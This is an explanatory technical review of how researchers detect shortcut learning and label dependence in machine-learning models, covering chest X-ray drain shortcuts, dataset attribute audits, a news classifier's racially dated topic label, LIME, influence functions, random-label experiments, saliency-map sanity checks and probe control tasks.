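*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of a network trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it, was 0.940 for X-rays with drains and 0.770 for those without. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The collection's labels are themselves indirect evidence of the disease, because software extracted them from written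 reports.

### Rating attributes by utility and detectability

Researchers found the problem with drains by inspecting images. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) propose a more systematic search that begins with the dataset. An attribute, such as the hospital or the type of camera, can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label, which they call utility, and leaves some trace in the image, which they call detectability.

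Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. One clinic took 500, of which 400 are malignant, and another took the other 500, of which 100 are malignant. Without knowing the clinic, both diagnoses are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the clinic is known, one diagnosis is four times as likely as the other, and the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits. The utility of the clinic is the difference, 0.28 bits. A model that recognised only the clinic would get 80% of the diagnoses right.

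To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to guess the attribute from the image. The accuracy of its guesses can mislead. Suppose the network finds no trace of the clinic in the pictures but recognises cancer perfectly. If it guesses "clinic A" for every malignant lesion and "clinic B" for every benign one, it will be right for 800 of the 1,000 photographs. Pavlak and colleagues therefore measure how much the guess, Â, reveals about the attribute among images with the same diagnosis:

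detectability = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

For the network that recognises only cancer, the guess never varies within a diagnosis, so both terms and the detectability are zero. Another network might recognise each clinic's camera and guess correctly for 90% of the images from each clinic, whatever the diagnosis. Of the 500 malignant lesions, it would assign 370 to clinic A, 360 correctly and 10 wrongly. The uncertainty about its guess would be 0.83 bits, falling to 0.47 once the true clinic is known. The benign lesions give the same figures with the clinics reversed. The detectability is the difference, 0.36 bits, which is half of the 0.72 bits for a network that always guesses the clinic correctly. Pavlak and colleagues rescale both measures and adjust them for chance agreement to compare attributes.

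The researchers tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs from two sites. In one trial they invented an attribute that was more common among malignant lesions but changed nothing in the images. Networks still predicted the attribute much better than chance, but the detectability measure correctly stayed close to zero.

In another trial, researchers compressed 1,000 images, choosing malignant ones more often, and trained models to recognise malignancy. They then tested the models on a set in which every benign image was compressed and no malignant one was. The stronger the link between compression and malignancy in the training data, the worse the models did, and with a strong link they fell below chance. The method detected 32 of the 36 combinations of alteration and strength. The four it missed all involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on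 the models.

### What the audits of real datasets found

Of HAM10000's real attributes, the source of the data concerned Pavlak and colleagues most, followed by skin type, rulers in the picture and purple ink marks. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) later applied an extended version of the method to 25,331 skin images from the ISIC 2019 dataset, using malignancy as the label.

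| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the top three attributes. Image size has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before training the networks, so other traces of the original size or the camera must have remained.

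To help interpret a utility of 0.05, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the label. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched those measured for the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They describe this drop as an approximate upper limit, because real attributes are less visible and their link with disease rarely reverses completely.

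The method also works on text and tables. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that used the specialty could still treat groups differently, because the gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records labelled by whether the patient died, many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. A missing reading can reflect how staff treated a patient as well as how ill the patient was.

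### Testing whether a model uses the shortcut

These ratings identify risks in a dataset, but they don't show that a particular model relies on any of the attributes. Someone with medical knowledge also has to decide which attributes are legitimate evidence, as age is for skin cancer because it is a risk factor. The method can rate only attributes that someone has recorded.

Finding an attribute in a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point about scanners, hospitals and demographic groups, and describes an experiment on a model for tissue images. Altering the model's output features to remove information about the source hospital lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model had encoded the hospital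 clearly, but most of its ability to detect disease did not depend on that information. Automated shortcut detectors can also raise false alarms. When Cajas and colleagues ran a set of them on artificial data with no shortcut, three reported a shortcut every time.

The same attribute can matter more to one model than to another. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, by training a probe on its image features. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than the earlier network's on the same collection, but they still see signs of a shortcut in how confidence changes from layer to layer. The comparison is uncertain because the drain labels for X-rays without pneumothorax came from another model. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these X-rays and found drains in three that were labelled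 "no drain".

A more direct test is to alter the image. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to X-rays that showed no disease. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept, the requested change was present in 89% to 99% of cases. They then tested whether the edits changed four publicly available models' predictions for other diseases.

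All four models changed their predictions of other findings when one finding was added to an X-ray. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed predictions of hernia. The model least affected overall, Ark+, still ranked X-rays with an added lung mass 20 to 58 percentile points higher for every other finding. Some of these changes may be correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else, but that would not explain the effect on hernia. Training a new model on both real and edited images removed most of the effect and improved accuracy in most tests. However, the edited images contained only one added finding each, and the new model tended to underpredict a disease when another was present.

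There is less public evidence about products that hospitals use, and much of it concerns accuracy. AuntMinnie's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* describes a comparison in which products approved for sale in Europe detected between 54.3% and 92.5% of collapsed lungs. These figures do not measure how much any product relied on chest drains. To measure that, an evaluator would at least have to report results separately for patients without drains.

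*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that hospitals test their installed software by varying how a CT scan was made, for example by simulating a lower radiation dose or using thicker slices. The researchers tried this on 21 cases with a publicly available model for finding lung nodules. The test needs only the altered scans and the software's output, so a hospital could run it on a commercial product without access to the training data.

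## A news classifier's label for Black Americans

A label can also go out of date. Newspaper staff name topics in the language of their time, and a model trained on their choices will apply the same conventions to stories written decades later. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) audits a classifier that assigns topics to news stories. The classifier was trained on *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007, and one of its topics was "blacks".

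### Where the label came from

The training articles come from the 1.8 million in the New York Times Annotated Corpus. According to *New York Times Article on NYT Annotated Corpus* (Sandhaus, 2009), the newspaper's indexing staff tagged more than 1.5 million of these by hand, using a fixed vocabulary of people, places, organisations and topics. The classifier uses the 600 most common labels. The corpus has labels for Asian Americans, but they were too rare to be included, so the classifier cannot apply one to a story about anti-Asian discrimination.

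The classifier represents words as lists of numbers from word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. These numbers came from a separate collection, Google News. Media Cloud, an open-source platform for studying online news, uses a topic model with the same components. Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues (2021) report in *Media Cloud* that the platform takes in roughly a million stories a day and adds the model's topics to every English one.

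"Blacks" is the 52nd most common label in the corpus, appearing on 22,332 articles (1.2%). A related label, "blacks (in US)", appears on 9,317. The label "blacks" and the word itself both became less common over the 20 years, and Bhargava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between them. If the word and the label were equally common, a correlation of that size across articles would mean that about 82% of the labelled articles contained the word. A classifier could then reproduce most of the indexers' decisions by looking for one word that was already becoming rarer.

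### Scores on old and new articles

The researchers assembled four sets of articles.

| Set | Articles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | Training articles with the label "blacks" |
| B | 5,000 | Training articles without it |
| C | 437 | US outlets that mainly serve Black communities, April 2023 |
| D | 8,163 | National US outlets, such as *USA Today*, April 2023 |

The classifier gives each article a score between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the label applies. The researchers' tool displays a label if the score is above 0.2. They expected set A to have the most stories above this threshold and set C the second most. But among the stories above 0.2, those from the Black outlets had the lowest scores of all four sets, lower even than those of the training articles that the indexers had not labelled "blacks". Raising the threshold would therefore tend to remove the Black outlets'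 stories first.

Bhargava and colleagues suggest that journalists at these outlets write differently from those whose articles were used to train the classifier and the numbers that represent words. The outlets may also cover different subjects. One of the researchers read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each set, summarised them and noted whether each portrayed a Black person or community. Many of the articles in sets A and D were about police, juries, lawsuits and violence against Black people. Set C had fewer stories about policing and more about individuals and systemic harms. An auditor could separate the effects of wording and subject by comparing stories about the same event from both kinds of outlet.

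The expectation for set C is also questionable, because a story that editors consider relevant to Black readers is not necessarily about Black people. The *Times* indexers also did not label articles by their relevance to any group of readers.

### How LIME assigns weights to words

To find out which words raised the scores, the researchers used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

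1. LIME makes many copies of the story with words missing. As *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes, it picks a random number of different words for each copy and deletes every occurrence of them.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
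4. It fits a linear model, which predicts the score by adding a fixed amount for each word that is present. These amounts are the word weights that the auditor reads.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy, g(z) is the linear model's prediction of that score, and π(z) is the weight of the copy. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words in the linear model so that a person can take in the result.

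They demonstrated LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The word was a shortcut, like the chest drains in X-rays, and it raised accuracy on the held-out messages too.

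The linear model is also LIME's main weakness. Suppose a classifier gives a story 0.5 if it contains "racism", "racial" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. With equal weights for the four possible versions of a story that uses both words, the best linear model starts at 0.2 and adds 0.2 for each word.

| "racism" | "racial" | Classifier's score | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
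| present | present | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| present | deleted | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| deleted | present | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If an editor cut the word "racism", the score would stay at 0.5, because "racial" is enough to keep it there. An auditor who saw a weight of 0.2 for "racism" might wrongly expect the score to fall. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that the weights are meaningful for linear models and some simple decision trees, but leaves more complex models for future work.

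LIME's random deletions add noise to its results. If a story has 400 different words, the average copy is missing about half of them and hardly resembles a news story. Bhargava and colleagues used 1,000 copies per story, which is not many for estimating hundreds of weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. An auditor can run LIME again with new random deletions to see which weights are stable. Retraining the classifier on random labels would show whether the explanations depend on the labels at all.

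### Stories about racism and Black Lives Matter

Bhargava and colleagues ran LIME on 20 random articles scoring above 0.2 from each set and averaged the weights of the ten most influential words. "Racial" and "racism" counted towards the label "blacks", as did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". This fits the training data, in which "discrimination" accompanied the label 17.34% of the time. The influential words included no terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people or LGBTQ+ people, perhaps only because the sampled articles did not mention them.

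To test whether the classifier had learned to detect stories about racism in general, the researchers chose some recent stories they suspected it would misclassify. Two were about discrimination against Asian Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Fox News story scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism". The CNN story scored 0.04, and the classifier labelled it as health coverage. The researchers concluded that the classifier responds to the word "racism", whichever group the story is about, and often misses stories that describe racism in other terms.

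They also chose four stories about the Black Lives Matter movement. Three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, and "Black" was the strongest predictor. A Fox News story about the movement's fundraising scored 0.02. The researchers attribute the low score to the story's use of "BLM" instead of the full name.

That explanation is plausible, but LIME can't confirm it. LIME only deletes words from a story, so it can't show what the score would have been if "Black" had appeared more often. The subject may also have mattered, since a story about fundraising shares much of its vocabulary with financial news. An auditor could test the explanation by replacing "BLM" with "Black Lives Matter" throughout and running the classifier again. Adding "racism" to the CNN story would similarly test the explanation for the other pair.

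Savage (2025) overstates the evidence in Media Cloud's own summary of the audit, *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, by writing that stories referring only to "BLM" "were missed entirely". The audit reports only one such story. The researchers picked the stories because they expected errors, so a newsroom can't use the results to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. The correlation between word and label and the scores of the four sets are based on far more articles.

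### Tracing a score to training articles

Even a perfect list of word weights would not explain why "racism" counts towards the label "blacks". The indexers may have given both "blacks" and "discrimination" to many articles that used the word "racism". Or "racism" and "blacks" may have similar word2vec vectors because they appear in similar contexts in Google News. To decide between these explanations, an auditor has to know which training examples produced the score, which is what training-data attribution studies.

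The obvious test is to remove one training article, retrain the classifier and see how the score changes. Doing this for every article would take 1.8 million training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls such leave-one-out retraining typically infeasible. Influence functions estimate its result from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. If z is a training example, the estimate is:

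change in the loss on the test story if z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the loss. The other terms are:

- ∇L(z), the gradient, says how steeply the loss on z rises or falls as each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) increases. It is large if the model fits z badly.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all training examples curves as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, and dividing by n gives the estimated change in the parameters if z is removed. Parameters that the rest of the data hold firmly in place change little.
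- ∇L(test) converts that change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the test story. The raised T means that the matching entries of the two lists are multiplied and the products added up.

A positive result means that the loss would rise without z, so z supported the label. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language models, where a positive score likewise means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example.

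As a simple example, suppose a classifier has one parameter, the score it gives to every article that contains "racism". Ten training articles contain the word, and four of them have the label "blacks", recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the loss is half the squared difference between score and label, training sets the score to the average, 0.4. For an article with the label, the gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the Hessian is 1. Removing that article should change the score by (1/10) × (−0.6) = −0.06, to 0.34. This is close to the score from retraining on the other nine articles, which is 3/9, or about 0.33.

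Koh and Liang's method can also estimate how a single prediction would change if an article were kept but its label were changed. This directly measures how much the prediction depends on that label. In the example, changing one label from 1 to 0 lowers the estimated score to 0.3, and retraining gives exactly the same score.

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. An image's influence could not be judged just by its resemblance to the test image or by whether they shared a label. For example, some training images of a 7 made the classifier less confident that another 7 was a 7.

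### When influence estimates fail

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise for networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended strongly on the test example. The cause of the fragility remained unclear, so *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the ways researchers validate the estimates.

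Adding up estimates for single examples can also give the wrong answer for a group. In the one-parameter model, adding the estimates for all four labelled articles predicts that removing them would lower the score by 4 × 0.06, to 0.16, but retraining on the remaining six gives 0. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for groups that brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true values. An auditor of the "blacks" label would probably need a method for groups, since no single article among 22,332 is likely to have much effect.

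Training also varies randomly, so removing one article may change the output less than repeating the training on identical data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore propose predicting how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. They show that influence functions arise from this approach without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, which may help explain why the estimates are sometimes useful for networks whose loss has a different shape.

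Other methods replace the formula. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes several families, including some that average an example's contribution over many subsets of the data and others that follow the model through training. It also warns that researchers have rarely considered people who manipulate attribution scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores training examples by how much information about the prediction would be lost without them.

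Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the right training data when the right data are known. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and a large set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained each pattern or fact. They used only the cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed data.

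For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern, but for words like "himself" the best result was 30%. For facts, the best result was 35% with one training collection and 26% with another, Wikipedia. A keyword search found the "himself" pattern every time, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the other patterns.

Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The evidence for facts was often weaker. For the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, the most consistent of the three versions of influence functions tested, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and used one type of network, so larger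 models may behave differently.

They ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct answer than a nearly identical wrong answer. Without that comparison, the method did poorly on two of the four patterns. An auditor of the news classifier could create a similar pair by deleting "racism" from the Fox News story, then look for training articles that influenced the two versions differently. The auditor could then remove those articles as a group and retrain the classifier to check whether the score of 0.35 depended on them.

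This would still leave out the effect of Google News on the numbers representing each word, which were fixed before the classifier was trained on any *Times* labels. Few outsiders could try it anyway, because the distributor's catalogue now lists Sandhaus (2008), *The New York Times Annotated Corpus*, as no longer available.

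## Experiments that retrain a model with random, coarser or no labels

The most direct test of label dependence is to retrain a model with different labels and change nothing else. Influence functions only estimate the effect of such retraining.

Outside auditors can seldom run these retraining experiments. They need the training inputs and code, which developers rarely share, and enough computing power to train the model several times with each set of labels, because results vary by chance from run to run. Obermeyer and colleagues could test a new label for the commercial health algorithm because its manufacturer worked with them. California's disclosure law would give an auditor only a summary of the training data, which is not enough to retrain a model.

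Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who trained their own networks on public datasets. It applies to commercial models only indirectly, by showing what labels change inside a network and how far an auditor can trust tools for examining a trained model.

### Networks can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as airplane and dog. When they gave every training picture a random label, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would achieve. With the correct labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training pictures and 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, a larger version learned 95.20% of more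 than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

Fitting the random labels took only somewhat longer than fitting the real ones. The networks could also fit labels for pictures of pure noise, and their error began to fall sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise pictures are easier to tell apart because they resemble one another less than photographs from the same category do.

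They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n is 50,000, d is 3,072, and 103,072 parameters are enough. The small Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was puzzling. If large networks could learn only simple rules, they would have a high error on training pictures with random labels. They fit those labels, so a limit on what they can learn does not explain why they do well on new pictures when the labels are real. The usual measures against memorising, such as a penalty on large weights, don't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues found that most networks still fitted random labels with these measures on, and still did well on real labels with them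 off.

Accuracy on training data gives an auditor no evidence that the labels are related to the inputs. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed at 100%, while accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

Training on random labels changes the output of almost any model that learns, so it is more useful as a control for other tests than as a measure of label dependence. If an explanation tool gives the same result for a network trained on correct labels and for one that memorised random labels, that result can't depend on what the labels mean.

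### What a network learns even from random labels

Some of what a network learns comes from the pictures alone. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 other pictures. It learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the second set had real or random labels. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can speed up later learning by itself, but the advantage remained when the researchers shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second round of training.

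Maennel and colleagues explain this by what happens in the first layer, which processes small patches of the picture. The layer's weights, taken together, come to vary along the same main directions as the patches do. They prove this for an idealised kind of input and observed it with real photographs, using both real and random labels. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels contains almost no information about whether the picture shows a dog, so it makes sense that the labels have little effect in this layer.

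With other settings, the same pre-training made the network learn the second set more slowly, because its later layers had specialised in the random labels. In both cases, the network ended up less accurate on real labels than one trained from scratch.

### Shuffling labels to test saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered for a classifier's output, much as LIME's word weights do for the words in a news story. People tend to judge these maps by whether they look sensible, for example whether they outline the bird in a picture of a bird. This test is unreliable because an edge detector also outlines the bird, without using a classifier.

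Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that uses shuffled labels:

1. Train a network on pictures with their real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the training pictures and train a network of the same design from scratch, until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Its accuracy on new pictures will be no better than chance.
3. Use one saliency method to make maps for the same test pictures from both networks.
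4. Compare each pair of maps, by eye and by how similarly they rank the pixels. Calculate the rank correlation once with the sign of each pixel's importance (for or against the category) and once without.

Saliency maps from a network trained on the true labels can be compared with maps from the same architecture trained on randomly assigned labels. If the maps hardly differ, the method isn't explaining anything that the network learned from the labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stayed the same after the diagnoses were randomized would reveal nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

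The simplest method Adebayo and colleagues tested computes the gradient, which is how much the score for a category would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Its maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and GradCAM, which uses the gradient in a late layer. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while it computes the gradient. Its maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the category, even when the network had learned only random labels. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. From both tests, they conclude that gradients and GradCAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM fail.

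With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs in the maps changed, but the shape of the digit was still easy to see. This is because both methods multiply by the input. The background in these pictures is black, stored as 0, so a background pixel gets an importance of 0 whatever its gradient. A white pixel in the digit, stored as 1, might get 0.3 from one network and −0.4 from the other. If the signs are ignored, both maps show a digit on an empty background. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input makes maps look alike whatever the model's parameters. They add that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

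### Criticism of the saliency test

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled labels only for two sets of small, simple pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes), where the object is the only thing in each picture. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that using such pictures can make a good saliency method fail the test. They criticise the version with random weights, because an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit. A map highlighting the digit would then be correct for both the trained and the untrained network.

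The same problem probably affects the version with shuffled labels. To memorise that a particular 3 is labelled "seven", a network has to use the strokes of that 3, because everything else in the image is black. Similar maps would then accurately describe two networks that use the same pixels in different ways.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct saliency map is known and should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one task, they joined pictures from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled each pair only by the picture from the first group. For the trained network, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso. For an untrained network, they highlighted both pictures. Because Guided Backpropagation passes on such tasks, Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer plain gradients.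 They also worry that a test both methods pass may be too weak to be very useful.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two more objections to the version with random weights. Randomising the last few layers leaves much of the network as it was, so an accurate map should also stay partly the same. The test also rewards noise, because maps of random dots, drawn afresh for each network, would look nothing alike and so would get an excellent result. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they randomised weights, but better when they blurred the parts of a picture that each map rated as important and measured how far the category's score fell.

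The objection about partly randomised networks does not apply to label shuffling, since both networks train from scratch. The objection about noise still applies, because a random saliency map would pass this test too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both checks as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for label shuffling, provided the auditor chooses pictures for which the two networks are likely to rely on different features. An auditor who can't retrain the model can still run the test on a similar network to decide which saliency methods to trust.

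### Control tasks for probes

A probe that predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb from a language model's activations may have found a distinction that the model makes, or it may have learned the distinction from its own training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much the probe can learn by itself.

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. The real task has 45 tags, and a word's tag can depend on the sentence. "Light" may be a noun, a verb or an adjective. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag to use in every sentence, so "light" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag, so it can only guess on words that weren't in its training sentences.

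selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network with 1,000 hidden units also predicted 92.8% of the random tags correctly. Hewitt and Liang invented those tags after ELMo was trained, so ELMo cannot use them as categories. A probe can therefore predict a category with high accuracy even when the category exists only in the probe's labels.

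Selectivity can also change the conclusion about which part of a model best represents a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes words easier to identify, which is usually enough to guess their part of speech. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer improved its selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

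Low selectivity does not prove that the model lacks the property. Barez and colleagues interpret it as leaving open whether the probe used relevant structure or something else. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its probe, made from a language model and a prompt, got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The difficulty arises partly because the control tag depends on the word's identity, which a language model's activations encode. The control task can therefore measure how well the model encodes words as well as how much the probe can memorise.

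A good control has to account for any shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't distinguish them. All 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity against the second control, with a mean AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

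Shuffling the labels many times also shows how well a probe can do by chance, which matters for small medical datasets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies this test to models of brain recordings. A probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670 with the real labels and averaged 0.517 with shuffled ones. But the shuffled scores varied so much (standard deviation 0.106) that the p-value was 0.099, which is what one would get if nine of 100 shuffles had scored at least as high as the real labels. The probe's score might therefore not depend on the diagnoses, although this analysis averaged each patient's recordings and was not the study's main measure. A probe that also had to recognise healthy people passed the same test, with a p-value of 0.0099.

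### Merging categories

Coarser labels keep part of the connection between pictures and categories that random labels destroy, so researchers can use them to test whether a network also learns distinctions that the labels leave out. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten categories into five unnatural pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a network on the five merged labels.

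Earlier work had found that, late in training, the activations in a network's last layer shrink towards a single point for each label. That would erase the difference between the airplanes and dogs in the first pair. Yang and colleagues found five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original categories. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

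To measure how much of the original information was left, they had a program split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. The classifier put 93% of new pictures in the correct original category, almost as many as a network of the same design trained on all ten labels.

Partway through training, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each original category, which later merged into five. When the researchers instead split each category at random to make 20 labels, the network again formed ten clusters before it separated the 20. The pictures seem to determine how the activations are grouped early in training, and the labels change that grouping later.

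The trained five-label network separates airplanes from dogs internally but assigns them the same label. Finding these smaller clusters shows an auditor that the structure is present, but not that the classifier draws a boundary between them. The researchers needed a second classifier to draw that boundary, and they had to specify that each label's cluster should split in two. Airplanes and dogs also look very different, and two breeds of terrier under one label might not separate so cleanly.

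### Eight categories instead of 1,000

Conversely, a network trained on fine labels can contain coarse structure. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet's pictures with between two and 64 labels and compared them with networks of the same design trained on the usual 1,000.

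They made the coarse labels automatically from an existing network's activations for all the training pictures. They found the direction in which the activations varied most and split the pictures at the median along it, which gives two categories. A second split along the next direction gives four, and n splits give 2ⁿ. Eight categories take three splits, so each label contains at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a label with 1,000 categories.

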